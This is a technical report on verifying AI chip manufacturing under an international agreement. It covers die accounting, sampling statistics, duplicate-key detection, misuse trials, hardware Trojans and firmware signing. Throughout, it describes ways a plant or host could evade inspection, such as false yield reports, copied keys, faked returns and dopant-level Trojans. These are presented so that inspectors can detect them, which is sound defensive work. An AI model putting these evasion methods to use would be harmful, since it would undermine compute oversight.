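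| | Resident inspectors | Unannounced visits | Remote monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every shift | A few days a month | Continuous, but only where there is a camera or sensor |
| Good at | Operating the socket, guarding the HSM, noticing odd behaviour | Finding undeclared equipment | Showing that a seal or cabinet stayed closed |
| Main weakness | People can be bribed, tired or expelled | The plant is unobserved in between | Staged scenes and blind spots |

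This procedure needs resident inspectors to run the socket. A plant could roughly halve the number of inspectors by certifying chips only during the day. At night the inspectors would lock their HSM, cameras would record the cabinet, and any chips the plant tested would wait until morning for their certificates.

Resident inspectors who stay at one site for years may become friendly with the people they check. Rotating inspectors regularly helps, as does pairing inspectors from different countries. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews, and the same could work for resident posts. A host might accept a Brazilian or Swiss engineer more easily than an American one, though it would still have the engineer escorted at all times.

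## Accounting for every die from wafer test to shipment

Resident inspectors could watch every signature a plant's HSM makes and still miss a tray of good dies that never went near it. To find such dies, they need to know how many the plant received and where each one is now. For any set of wafers,

dies received = certified + destroyed as scrap + held in stock + in process.

Each die belongs in exactly one of the four categories on the right. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts for plutonium, but they have to allow for measurement errors because much of the material is powder or liquid. Dies are separate objects, so this balance should be exact.

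### The records behind each number

The number of dies received is the number of wafers multiplied by the number of dies on each. Inspectors should check both figures, because a designer can change the die size. CSET calculates that a wafer holds 120 of the 456-square-millimetre compute dies in Huawei's original Ascend 910. If Huawei removed six cores and changed nothing else, 131 would fit. An inspector who kept using the old figure would miss 11,000 dies in a batch of 1,000 wafers. Photographing one wafer from each box would prevent this.

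Wafer test produces a wafer map, a grid with the result for every position. If each die also stores its own lot, wafer and coordinates, inspectors can still match it to the map after the wafer is cut. Some companies already do this. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes how the company writes this information into a chip during the initial test. NVIDIA has done the same with its Tegra processors, according to the source code of U-Boot, an open-source program that starts computers. The Tegra identifier has 64 bits: 26 for the lot, 6 for the wafer, 9 each for the X and Y coordinates, and the rest for the fab, vendor and chip model.

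A plant could still write a dead die's coordinates into a good one. To prevent this, inspectors could record a physical fingerprint of every die that powers up at wafer test, using PUF cells that play no part in its keys. They could then check the fingerprint whenever they see the die again.

| Category | Record | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The foundry's delivery note and the wafer maps | Inspectors count the wafers and photograph a sample |
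| Certified | The HSM log, and the shipping list for chips that have left | Inspectors compare both with the registry |
| Destroyed as scrap | A destruction record that lists die identifiers | Inspectors retest a sample, then watch the destruction |
| Held in stock | The store's inventory | Inspectors seal the store and open random trays |
| In process | The plant's lot-tracking system | Inspectors stop all movements and count |

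Dies in process are the easiest to lose track of, because they are spread across several machines, companies and trucks. Inspectors should count the dies at every site on the same day, because a firm with two sites could otherwise show them the same tray at one site on Monday and at the other on Tuesday. Dies that stay in process for longer than, say, 90 days should go into the sealed store.

In the version of OpenTitan's provisioning steps that Google's Open Se Cura project publishes, an appliance can collect every die identifier before the wafers leave for packaging and send the encrypted list to a cloud service. This step is optional, but an agreement should make it compulsory and give inspectors a copy of the list so they know how many dies the packaging plant should receive.

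Chip companies have their own reasons to keep such records. *Silicon Provenance* (2026), from the chip equipment and materials association SEMI, summarises a talk by AMD's Prabhu Jayanna. He wants a permanent record of every major step from wafer fabrication to distribution, and third-party audits of the results. A plant that did this would already have most of the data an inspector needs.

### How each discrepancy appears

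Inspectors should compare the records die by die, since errors in the totals can cancel out.

| Discrepancy | In the registry | In the die balance |
|---|---|---|
| Unbound chip | Nothing | A working die that the plant lists as scrap, stock or in process, or a die that is missing |
| Duplicated key | One normal entry | One certified die, and a second die that looks like an unbound chip |
| Certificate without a chip | One normal entry | A certified die that is really in the scrap store, or that never existed |

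If the plant uses a dead die's identifier to certify something other than a chip, such as a laptop, the HSM log will list that die as certified even though it is in a tray of rejects. An inspector who reads the identifiers in the tray, or matches its contents to the wafer map, will find the conflict.

The balance can also expose a duplicated key without anyone inspecting the keys. The second chip with the same key contains a die from a specific position on a specific wafer, and the plant has to explain why that die has no certificate of its own, just as it would for an unbound chip.

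### Good dies among the rejects

A plant can hide good dies by reporting them as rejects, which is the kind of false yield report that CSST is meant to prevent. Suppose a test floor receives 1,000 wafers of 62 dies each, or 62,000 dies, and 60% of them work. If the plant declares a yield of 55%, it reports 34,100 good dies instead of 37,200 and hides the other 3,100 among 27,900 declared rejects.

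At the end of the month, the plant lists 30,000 dies as certified, 4,100 as in process, 27,900 as held in stock and none as destroyed. These add up to 62,000, so the accounts appear to balance.

An outsider would struggle to show that 55% is too low. Even basic reports about yield can be unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* discusses a Korean report about the Ascend 910B whose meaning varied with the translation tool. In one translation, four out of five chips were unusable, while in another, four out of five had defects but might still work with some cores disabled.

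Yields of other products from the same production line can provide a rough check on a chip's reported yield. Epoch AI notes that yield falls exponentially as dies get larger. If a die half the size has a yield of 77%, the larger die should yield about 0.77 × 0.77, or 59%. But the two designs can differ in other ways, so a four-point gap between reported and expected yield is only a reason to look more closely.

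Retesting a random sample of the rejects is much better evidence. If there are *R* declared rejects, *h* of them are really good, and the inspector retests *n*, the chance of finding at least one good die is approximately

1 − (1 − *h*/*R*)^*n*.

Here *h*/*R* is 3,100/27,900, or one in nine. With 26 retests, the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding a good die, because the chance of finding only dead ones is (8/9)²⁶, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3*R*/*h* retests. The formula slightly understates the inspector's chances because the inspector doesn't test any die twice, but the difference is tiny unless the sample is a large share of the pile.

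| Good dies hidden | Declared yield | Declared rejects | Retests for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,100 | 55% | 27,900 | 26 |
| 310 | 59.5% | 25,110 | About 240 |
| 31 | 59.95% | 24,831 | About 2,300 |

The inspector should draw the sample of rejects from the whole batch, because a plant could hide the 3,100 good dies by declaring about 83 wafers a total loss. Retesting every reject on five wafers would take about 140 tests on average but have only a 35% chance of including one of the 83. Testing 26 rejects from across the batch would work much better.

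The inspector should also choose dies by their coordinates, instead of taking them from a tray that the plant brings out. If the inspector asks for the die from row 4, column 7 of wafer 612, the plant can't substitute a more convenient one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends a similar approach for finished chips, in which inspectors name a random sample by identifier and the operator provides access to it.

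Small thefts become easier to detect if the plant repeats them. Suppose it hides 310 dies in every batch and the inspector does only 26 retests per batch. The chance of finding a hidden die is about 28% in one batch but 96% over ten. SemiAnalysis expects Ascend production to need at most 20,000 wafers a month, or 20 batches of 1,000. The inspector would probably catch a plant working at that scale within two weeks.

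Sampling can deter a host that wants to stay in the agreement. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies the cryptographic idea of a covert adversary, a cheater who will break the rules only if nobody finds out. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught is greater than the expected gain. With a 28% chance of detection in each batch, that loss would have to exceed about 3.6 times the gain from the batch. If the host doesn't mind being caught, sampling can still reveal the cheating but won't deter it.

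### Making sure the retest is honest

Retesting rejected dies on the plant's own equipment may falsely show good dies as bad again. The test program could fail any die on a secret list, or the plant could have set fuses in good dies to make them look dead. Inspectors should run the agreed program on a tester they control and secretly mix in some dies they know to be good. If those dies fail, something is wrong with the tester. Inspectors should also send a few of the rejects that don't respond at all to a laboratory to find out why.

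An honest plant will also reject some good dies, perhaps because a probe made poor contact. If 1% of the rejects at an honest plant pass on a second try, an inspector who retests 26 has a 23% chance of finding at least one good die. With 240 retests, the chance is 91%. Finding one good die should therefore lead to more tests rather than an accusation. The inspector needs to establish how often rejects normally pass a retest, ideally from batches in which inspectors watched the original test.

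Telling 310 hidden dies apart from this kind of error would take many more tests. The hidden dies would raise the share of rejects that pass from about 1% to about 2.2%. In a sample of 240, the inspector would expect about five passes instead of two or three, a difference that could easily be chance. A sample of a few thousand would make the difference clear, and testing that many is still practical on whole wafers, where a tester can move quickly from die to die.

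### Dies that have left the building

Retesting will not find the good dies if the plant removes them instead of mislabelling them. If it takes the 3,100 hidden dies out of the building and leaves the 24,800 real rejects, an inspector could retest every die in the reject store without finding a good one.

A count would reveal the theft, because the store should contain 27,900 dies. The plant could fill the gaps with 3,100 dead dies from an older batch. The count would then be right, and every die retested would still fail, as expected. The inspector would have to notice that the substitutes were not the dies on the wafer maps.

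This is easiest to prevent before the wafers are cut. A missing die would leave an obvious hole in a whole wafer, so inspectors should count the wafers, choose their sample and do their retests then. During cutting, a sheet of adhesive tape holds the dies in place. A machine then picks out the good dies and leaves the rejects, so the tape shows which dies were removed. In the example, the tape from an average wafer should have about 34 empty places and 28 rejects. If the plant has taken another three dies, three places that the map marks as rejects will be empty.

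Inspectors should photograph each sheet after picking and keep it sealed with the rejects still attached. A laser mark made on the back of every die before cutting would let them identify a die that had come loose or no longer powered up. The plant should keep the pieces of any dies that break. If it didn't have to show the pieces, it could remove a few dies from every batch and report them as broken.

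Seals protect the die count between inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes seals that have unique identifiers and are designed to show clear signs of tampering. At a chip plant, inspectors could seal boxes of wafers for the trip to the packager and record the seal numbers with the contents. The packager's inspectors would check the seals and count the dies before anyone opened a tray. An unbroken seal only shows that nothing was removed after sealing, so it can't reveal dies that were already missing.

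The balance also leaves out wafers that never reach the test floor. A foundry could make 1,100 wafers, deliver 1,000 and send the other 100 to an undeclared tester. To catch this, inspectors at the foundry would have to compare the number of wafers started with the number that left. Scher and Thiergart rate physical inspection of fabs, including inventory audits, cameras and interviews with employees, as highly feasible within a year. Aarne and Petrie also propose registering the chipmaking equipment and checking at random that each machine is on its declared production line.

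### Rejects that can still compute

So far we have treated each die as either working or failed, but AI chip makers sell dies with some of their cores turned off. This lets them sell a die with a defect in one core, and it means a die can fail the maker's standard and still be useful.

| Chip | Cores on each compute die | Cores enabled on each die in the product |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 144 | 132 |
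| NVIDIA B200 | 80 | 74 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 32 | 30 to 32 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | Unknown, possibly 32 | 20 to 25 |

NVIDIA's white paper describes the H100's full design, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* gives the number of enabled cores. The B200 figures come from Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia’s B200*. CSET offers two explanations for the 910B's smaller number of cores. Huawei may have used a 32-core design and turned off the cores that SMIC couldn't make reliably, or may have designed a smaller die.

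NVIDIA couldn't sell a die with only 60 working cores as half of a normal B200, but the die would have 81% as many cores as one it could sell. A government that needed computing power would still want it. Chips may also fail testing because they run too slowly or too hot. The lecture slides *Hardware Metering* (Tehranipoor, 2018) treat such "out-of-spec" chips as a separate problem from defective ones, because a factory could ship them with valid identifiers.

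The dies that really failed might therefore have more total computing power than the good dies hidden by a false yield report. In the example, 24,800 dies really failed. If 30% of them still averaged 60% of a normal die's performance, those 7,440 dies would be equal to about 4,460 good ones, which is more than the 3,100 the plant hid.

Even an honest plant will have many rejects that can compute, so finding one is not evidence of cheating. The plant should declare how many cores work on each rejected die, and the inspector should compare the retest with the declaration. It would be suspicious if the plant listed a die as having 12 working cores and the retest found 74. The sampling formula still applies, but *h* is now the number of dies that the plant has seriously misdescribed.

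The agreement should define scrap as a die that will never do AI work. If any part of a die can run AI calculations, the plant should either certify the die as a lower-grade chip or destroy it. The certificate should state the number of working cores so that the registry records the host's computing power accurately.

### Destruction, returns and engineering samples

The plant should not destroy any rejects until inspectors have counted them and chosen their sample, because nobody can tell how many of the dies worked after they have been crushed. Cracking a die puts it beyond repair, so the harder task is making sure that the right dies go into the crusher. Inspectors should check the laser marks against the list immediately before crushing and stay until the machine has finished. If any of the dies had certificates, the registry should revoke them the same day.

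Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. For dies, crushing them at the plant would be better, because a truckload of rejects might contain thousands that still compute. The host would also be reluctant to let its scrap leave the country, since a rival could learn a lot about its designs from a failed chip.

When a customer returns a chip, it moves from certified to held in stock, which leaves the total in the balance unchanged, and the registry suspends its certificate. Returned chips need close attention because the plant may write to their fuses again. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* lists returns among the stages where this usually happens. If the plant repairs the chip, it should go through supervised final test again and get a new certificate before it leaves.

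An owner could also hide a working chip by faking its return. The owner would send back a dead package with the working chip's markings, and the registry would cancel the certificate. The real chip would still be running, but it would no longer be on any list. The alleged Super Micro scheme was similar, with replica servers standing in for real ones. A returned chip that still works should prove its identity with a signature. If it is dead, inspectors should open the package and check the mark on the die.

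Engineering samples are early or experimental chips that a designer uses for testing, and they can be better than the final product. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese sellers were offering a version of NVIDIA's A100 with 7,936 cores, more than the official product has. The model with 96 gigabytes of memory cost between $18,000 and $19,800 on eBay. It was unclear whether the cards were samples that had leaked from NVIDIA's laboratory or a special version made for one customer.

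Samples should therefore be included in the accounting from the first wafer onward. Each one could get a short-lived certificate that names the laboratory borrowing it and the date it is due back. A designer may need hundreds of samples with open debug ports. Open ports make a sample's attestations unreliable, so inspectors should visit the laboratory and count the samples. When the project ends, the samples should be crushed with the other scrap.

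### Sampling finished chips

The same mathematics applies to chips that have passed every test and are ready to ship. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a small random sample, such as one in 1,000, for extensive testing and detailed imaging. If *p* is the sampling rate and a batch contains *n* compromised chips, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 1,000 compromised chips and a sampling rate of one in 1,000, the probability of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Their footnote gives the right figure but describes the formula as the probability that the sample contains none of the compromised chips, which is actually (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about 37%.

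| Compromised chips | Chance of sampling at least one at a rate of one in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Sampling one chip in 1,000 is reasonable for catching large-scale cheating. For Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026, it would mean taking 1,500 chips. But it wouldn't reliably catch a plant that compromised only 100 chips. For a 95% chance of including at least one of those, the inspector would have to sample about 3% of Huawei's output, or 45,000 chips, which would be far too many to examine in detail.

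These figures also depend on the tests detecting every compromised chip in the sample. If they detect only half, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised chips falls from 63% to 39%. Sampling finished chips also can't replace retesting rejects, because the sample excludes any die that the plant never presented as finished.

Every chip that inspectors take apart also has to appear in the balance as destroyed. Otherwise, inspections would create a gap between the number of chips in the registry and the number in use.

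### Finding two chips with one key

When two devices accidentally get the same key, the duplicate can normally be detected because each device has its own certificate and both certificates contain the same public key. In *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, Parsovs (2020) analysed the public list of certificates and found that cards belonging to different people contained the same private key. The manufacturer had generated some keys outside the chips and then loaded them, which the security requirements prohibited.

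The Estonian newspaper Postimees reported in *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* that an investigation had found 74,581 cards whose keys had been generated outside the chip. Verifying the problem took nearly 18 months. One investigator thought the manufacturer, Gemalto, had probably done it to save time, because a card could need several minutes to generate its own key. The police agency that issued the cards had not known. Gemalto denied any violation. An HSM that compared each new public key with all earlier ones would have immediately stopped a second card with the same key.

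A plant that deliberately copies a key onto a second chip will certify only one of the two, so the list of public keys will contain no duplicates. Only an independent count of the physical chips, or two chips responding with the same key, will reveal the copy.

*Integrated Circuits Metering for Piracy Protection and Digital Rights Management* (Koushanfar, 2011) notes that looking for duplicates works well if many of the chips are online and the inspector can query them. That is likely when a dishonest foundry sells extra chips to ordinary customers, but much less likely when a government keeps the copies.

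If both copies are at declared sites, inspectors can find them with a simultaneous count. On an agreed day, no chips move, and inspectors at each site count the chips and collect a signature from each one during the same few minutes. A data centre with 1,001 chips and 1,000 registry entries has one chip too many, and two chips that sign with the same key must be copies. Avellar and Grunewald point out that this kind of check requires a reliable record of which chips should be at the site, so inspectors need the plant's shipping list.

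Inspectors can make smaller checks between counts. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an inspector requesting a particular chip and confirming that its serial number matches. This shows that the owner hasn't secretly sold the chip. If the chip has a device identity key, the inspector should also ask for a signature.

The registry could also catch copies that answer at different times. At each check, it would give the chip a new random number to keep in protected memory and return at the next check. Suppose chip A receives the number 58 on Monday and its copy checks in on Tuesday. The copy has the right key but lacks the number, so the registry raises an alarm. A copy that never checks in would still go undetected, unless it needed a licence that only the registry could renew.

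### How often honest chips would make the same key

Two chips could also generate the same key by chance. If *n* chips each choose a key at random from 2^*b* possibilities, the chance of at least one repeat is approximately

1 − exp(−*n*²/2^(*b*+1)).

The number of chips is squared because every chip could match every other one. A million chips form about 500 billion pairs.

| Bits of real randomness | Chance of a repeat among one million chips |
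|---|---|
| 256 | About 4 in 10⁶⁶ |
| 64 | About 1 in 37 million |
| 48 | 0.2% |
| 40 | 37% |

If keys contain 256 random bits, inspectors can ignore coincidence and treat any key shared by two chips as a sign that something has gone wrong. But a 256-bit key may contain much less randomness than its length suggests. A faulty generator might start from one of only 2⁴⁰ internal states and stretch it into a 256-bit key that looks normal. Among the 3 million compute dies in Huawei's chips for 2026, a generator that weak would have a 98% chance of producing at least one repeat.

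The absence of repeats is much weaker evidence. With only 40 bits of randomness, a million chips would still have a 63% chance of producing no repeats. Yet an attacker could find any chip's key by trying about a trillion starting states, which a government could easily do.

If inspectors find a repeat, they should suspect every chip with the same random number generator. Taiwan's authorities were slow to do this with the country's digital identity cards. *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards* reports that researchers could calculate the private keys of at least 184 cards, although the cards had security certifications from American, Canadian and German agencies. The cards' generator often got stuck in a short, repeating pattern, and 46 of the keys shared the same prime number.

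The researchers first searched for shared primes and reported the results in April 2012. *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards* says the authority initially revoked only the certificates whose keys shared a prime. But only 103 of the 184 weak keys did, so the other 81 would have passed that check. The authority later had to contact 408 registration offices to trace and replace the vulnerable cards from the same batch.

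Inspectors should stop the production line as soon as the HSM finds a repeated key. If the plant let the chip try again, the new key would probably be unique but just as easy to guess. Until someone finds the fault, certified chips whose keys came from the same generator should go back to the sealed store or, if they have shipped, have their certificates suspended.

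## Checking that a valid key sits in a compliant chip

Chips from a plant that has passed every check so far could still violate every rule in the agreement. Those checks establish that inspectors have accounted for every die, that no two chips share a key, and that a test in the socket has confirmed each key is inside its package. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, an essay on how secure hardware reaches its users, says a remote verifier needs to know both that a signature comes from a key tied to the expected hardware and that the hardware behaves as advertised. Provisioning can establish only the first.

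A valid key leaves four questions open:

- Does the root of trust control the compute cores? Baker and colleagues warn that it could be a decoy, a security core that answers every challenge correctly while the AI circuits beside it run anything.
- Can a test or repair mode reopen the chip after provisioning?
- Is the source of random numbers sound, or can the designer predict the keys?
- Will the designer sign firmware that ignores the rules?

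Testing finished chips can largely answer the questions about the cores and the test modes. It helps less with randomness, and it cannot show what a chip's designer will sign in the future.

### Trying to misuse a finished chip

The inspectorate should pick finished chips at random after the HSM has certified them, and try to use them in its own lab in ways the rules forbid.

| Trial | What a compliant chip does | What another result suggests |
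|---|---|---|
| Run a standard AI calculation with approved firmware and a valid licence | Runs at its declared speed | The chip is broken, or its declared performance is false |
| Change one byte of the firmware | Keeps the compute cores off | The cores don't depend on the signature check |
| Load an old signed version with a known flaw | Keeps the cores off | The host could undo a security fix |
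| Start the chip with the root of trust switched off | Keeps the cores off | The root of trust is a decoy |
| Let a licence run out during a calculation | Stops at the limit | The counter or the lock doesn't work |
| Move the chip to the state for failure analysis | Keeps the cores off | The host can "return" chips and go on using them |

The inspector has to run the ordinary calculation first, because a dead chip would pass all the other trials. If a package has two compute dies, the inspector should repeat the trials on each die.

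The failure-analysis trial is easy to overlook. An OpenTitan chip in the failure-analysis state no longer matches its certificate, which protects the registry from false reports. But a host could still train a model in secret without a certificate, as long as the chip's cores run.

An inspector may have no way to switch off the root of trust in a finished package. Engineers could then destroy that circuit in a sample chip with a focused ion beam, a tool for cutting individual wires, and see whether the cores still start. If they do, the root of trust doesn't control them, but a failure to start is weaker evidence that it does, since the cut may have broken something else.

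Inspectors can read the lifecycle state and the debug fuses quickly enough to check every chip, and the values should match the certificate. Because a dishonest chip could report false values, inspectors should also try to open the debug port. The misuse trials are slower. At an hour per chip, testing one in 1,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 would keep one bench busy around the clock for about nine weeks.

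These trials catch a lock that visibly fails, but they may miss a hidden bypass that responds only to a signal the inspector never sends. Engineers call a malicious change to a circuit a hardware Trojan. It has a trigger that sets it off and a payload that does the damage. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* that the best triggers are small, depend on dozens of rare events, and are easy for the attacker to set off but not for a tester. One defence is to pack a chip's layout so tightly that a foundry has no room to add anything. The researchers examined more than 60 layouts of three designs protected by defences of this kind and found that they still left openings, sometimes thousands.

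The analysis assumes an honest designer and honest testing after fabrication. In a rival state, the designer could put the Trojan in the official design and leave room for it.

The number of chips to examine also depends on who made the change. If the designer hid a bypass in the masks, every chip has it, so examining one chip closely is better than examining a thousand quickly. If the foundry altered 1% of its wafers, the inspector needs a random sample of about 300 chips for a 95% chance of including an altered one.

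### Why random-looking numbers prove little

Statistical tests are good at finding a broken random number generator. They are poor at finding one that somebody weakened on purpose, as Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, showed with a design based on the generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. That generator produces each 128-bit number as

*r* = AES_*K*(*c*),

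where AES is a standard cipher, *K* is a secret key and *c* is a counter. The generator regularly refreshes both *K* and *c* from a physical source of noise, so an attacker would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ possibilities.

The researchers changed the doping (the impurities that determine how silicon conducts) of a few transistors. This fixed *K* and all but *n* bits of *c* at constant values. Somebody who knows the constants needs at most 2^*n* guesses, and the attacker can choose *n*. The weakened generator still passed its built-in self-test and the standard test suite from NIST, the US standards agency. AES is designed to turn even a simple count into output that looks random.

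An inspector could collect many outputs from one chip and look for repeats. If 32 unpredictable bits remain, the test is easy, since about 160,000 outputs give a 95% chance of a repeat. If 64 bits remain, the inspector needs about ten billion outputs, or 170 gigabytes, from a single chip. The host could still guess the keys in that case, because 10,000 processors each trying a billion values a second would cover all 2⁶⁴ in about three weeks.

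AES always gives the same output for the same inputs, so a better test is for the inspector to supply *K* and *c*, calculate the right answer on an ordinary computer and compare it with the generator's output. A generator with a fixed *K* would fail at once. But the test needs an access path into the generator, which must be closed before the chip ships, and a dishonest designer could build a generator that works properly only during the test.

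The key would be safer if it didn't depend entirely on the chip's random number generator. While the chip is in the shielded test socket, the inspector's equipment could send it a random number to mix into its secret, much as Caliptra owners add field entropy, and then erase its own copy of the number. Predicting the generator's output would then not be enough for the host to work out the key. This doesn't help if the chip ignores the inspector's number or leaks the finished key.

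### Comparing a few chips with the agreed design

Engineers can look for a hidden circuit by removing a chip's layers one at a time, photographing each with a scanning electron microscope and comparing the images with the layout. Baker and colleagues divide the work into checking that the chip matches the claimed layout, that the layout matches the claimed circuit, and that the circuit has no backdoor. If the designer put a bypass in the official design, the images will still match the layout, so experts also have to review the design.

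The best public test of image comparison used much older technology than AI chips. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes tests on four chips with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so they made 40 small changes to the layouts and looked for the differences. They found 37. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where one speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells, the small standard circuits that make up a chip's logic.

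The comparison also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of 1.5 million, or one in 3,000. At that rate, a root of trust with 300,000 cells would produce about 100 false alarms, which analysts could check by hand, but a die with a billion cells would produce over 300,000 false alarms. Inspectors should therefore concentrate on the root of trust and the wires that connect it to the compute cores, even though this could miss a bypass elsewhere.

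Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalyzed the same images with a better method and missed none of the changes. But at every feature size they found pairs of cells that look the same or nearly the same from the back of the chip but do different things. Many were opposites, such as XOR and XNOR gates. By swapping such cells, they designed a backdoor for Ibex, the open-source processor that OpenTitan uses. The backdoor would not show up in the images, and it gives an attacker privileges that the processor should deny.

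They recommend identifying these pairs in advance and keeping them out of sensitive designs, with little effect on area or speed. An agreement could require this for the root of trust. Doping changes like those in the Intel-based generator are harder to rule out because the wiring still looks normal. Special microscopy can reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect imaging an entire die this way to be costly and difficult.

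AI chips have much smaller features than any chip in the Bochum study. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of research on hardware reverse engineering, charts 40 publications on taking chips apart. Only four deal with FinFETs, the type of transistor in most current AI chips, and none with the newer gate-all-around type. Companies and intelligence agencies may have better, unpublished methods. An inspectorate should test its laboratory on chips of the same generation as those it will inspect before relying on the laboratory's results.

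A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning them all at once, using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, which would make speed less of an obstacle. This would use up to 100 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, plus a lot of expensive equipment.

Infrared imaging leaves the chip intact, because silicon is transparent to infrared light. *Archive for the ‘IRIS’ Category*, a bunnie studios blog about infrared inspection, describes using this imaging to put an upper limit on the amount of memory in a chip. Software can't reliably find hidden memory, but even a cheap home infrared setup can show the memory blocks. Compute cores are much larger, so the same method should reveal whether a die has more cores than its designer declared, though it can't show whether an individual gate is correct.

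X-rays show finer detail. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) describes a method with a resolution of four nanometres that could check whether a chip matches its design without destroying it. Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* reports that collecting the data for the image took 40 hours, which could in theory fall to one hour. But at that resolution, a single slice through the largest AI die would have about 54 trillion points, so for now the method suits small areas. It also needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building.

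The host has to be able to trust the laboratory too, because an inspectorate could falsely report a backdoor in a chip that no longer exists. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, an online forum discussion, suggests registering some deliberately altered chips along with the real ones, with a sealed record of which are altered. Opening the record afterwards would show whether the laboratory had found the altered chips and cleared the good ones. The discussion also raises the question of how to link a half-destroyed chip to its identity once it can no longer sign anything. The laser mark on the back of the die would help if the laboratory photographed it and collected a signature from the chip before starting.

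### How much checking each chip should get

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reach a similar conclusion about chipmaking as a whole. They model threats from design through manufacturing, identify the attacks with the greatest impact, and find that no existing countermeasure provides enough protection by itself. They argue for combining layers of defence and giving the most assurance to the products and production steps where a successful attack would do the most harm.

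Misuse trials miss hidden triggers, statistical tests miss a weakened generator, and imaging misses lookalike cells and any bypass included in the official design. Combining the methods makes cheating harder because a bypass would have to evade all of them. However, the gaps are not independent, because a designer who knows every test can plan a bypass that evades them all.

Tiered assurance also makes sense because the strongest methods don't scale. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that they require special laboratories, skilled analysts and a lot of time per chip, so most organisations rely on quick functional checks. For Huawei's output, a reasonable division might be:

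| Check | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Signature, lifecycle state and debug fuses | All 1.5 million |
| Misuse trials | 1,500 |
| Infrared images to count cores and memory blocks | A few hundred |
| Layer-by-layer imaging of the root of trust | About 100 for each version of the masks |

By the same reasoning, the chips inside the plant's HSMs deserve the closest examination, because a rigged HSM could affect every certificate it signs.

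Ilhan and colleagues also propose neutral third-party verifiers and ways to share data without revealing trade secrets, both of which would be useful for imaging. Huawei is unlikely to give its layouts to an American laboratory, but it might let a neutral one compare them with the images and report only the mismatches.

### Who can sign the firmware

After the inspectors leave, a designer that controls the firmware can sign a version that ignores licences, so it doesn't need a hidden circuit.

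Baker and colleagues treat this as a key-management problem, and suggest that revoking keys could transfer the authority to approve firmware from the designer to a verifier of the parties' choosing. On the test floor, the transfer could work like this:

1. The chip arrives with a digest of the designer's public key, *A*, in its fuses.
2. The tester writes the digests of two new keys into spare fuses. The designer holds one of the private keys and the inspectorate holds the other.
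3. The tester blows a fuse that permanently revokes *A*.
4. The inspector confirms that the chip runs firmware with both new signatures, and rejects firmware signed with *A* or with only one of the new keys.

Caliptra already has a place for two firmware signatures, one from the vendor and one from the owner, so this may not require a large design change. The chip also needs a firmware version number, stored in fuses, that can only go up. Otherwise the host could reload old firmware that both sides had signed before anyone discovered a flaw in it.

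Shared signing gives the inspectorate a veto over security fixes. If hackers were attacking the host's data centres, a two-month review would be too slow. The agreement should set a short deadline for reviewing urgent fixes and let a neutral party sign them if the inspectorate misses it.

The lowest layer of firmware needs a separate check because each stage of the start-up process measures the next one, but nothing measures the first. Malicious code in that layer could therefore hide itself. Baker and colleagues suggest physically scanning the memory that contains the layer. Its code is often permanent, which prevents the designer from replacing it later but also prevents anyone from repairing a flaw in it.

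A verifier also needs a trustworthy list of firmware digests to compare attestations with. A designer who supplies the list could include the digest of firmware that ignores the rules. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides emulate a compliant start-up on a system that keeps the host's code private, and record the measurements together.

### Revocation and repeated attestation after shipment

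Researchers have extracted secret keys from secure hardware that was already in use, including certified products. A chip may therefore leave the plant with the only copy of its key, and a year later someone may have another copy on a laptop. The plant's records would still be accurate about the chip when it left, but they wouldn't show that its key had since been copied. The registry therefore has to be able to withdraw a certificate, and every verifier has to check for withdrawals.

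The right response depends on which key leaked. If only the attestation key leaks on a chip like the H100, a firmware update gives the chip a new one, and verifiers can reject signatures from the old one. If the fused secret leaks, an attacker can calculate the new key too, so the registry should revoke the device certificate and treat the chip as unbound.

If the flaw affects a whole model, revoking every certificate could leave the registry unable to identify 1.5 million chips. Inspectors would have to rely on seals, cameras and physical counts until the owner replaced the chips. Flaws are common enough to plan for. According to an Intel report cited by Baker and colleagues, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's root-of-trust and confidential-computing technologies in 2024.

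One attestation also shows only which firmware the chip was running at that moment. An owner could start the approved version for the inspector and switch to another one that evening. Baker and colleagues list several ways to detect this:

- Firmware could permanently remove the option to turn off signature checks.
- A counter in the hardware could go up by one for every clock cycle that the chip runs without properly signed firmware.
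- The verifier could send challenges at random times and require an answer too quickly for the owner to restart the chip.
- Electricity meters could show whether the chip had run continuously between checks.

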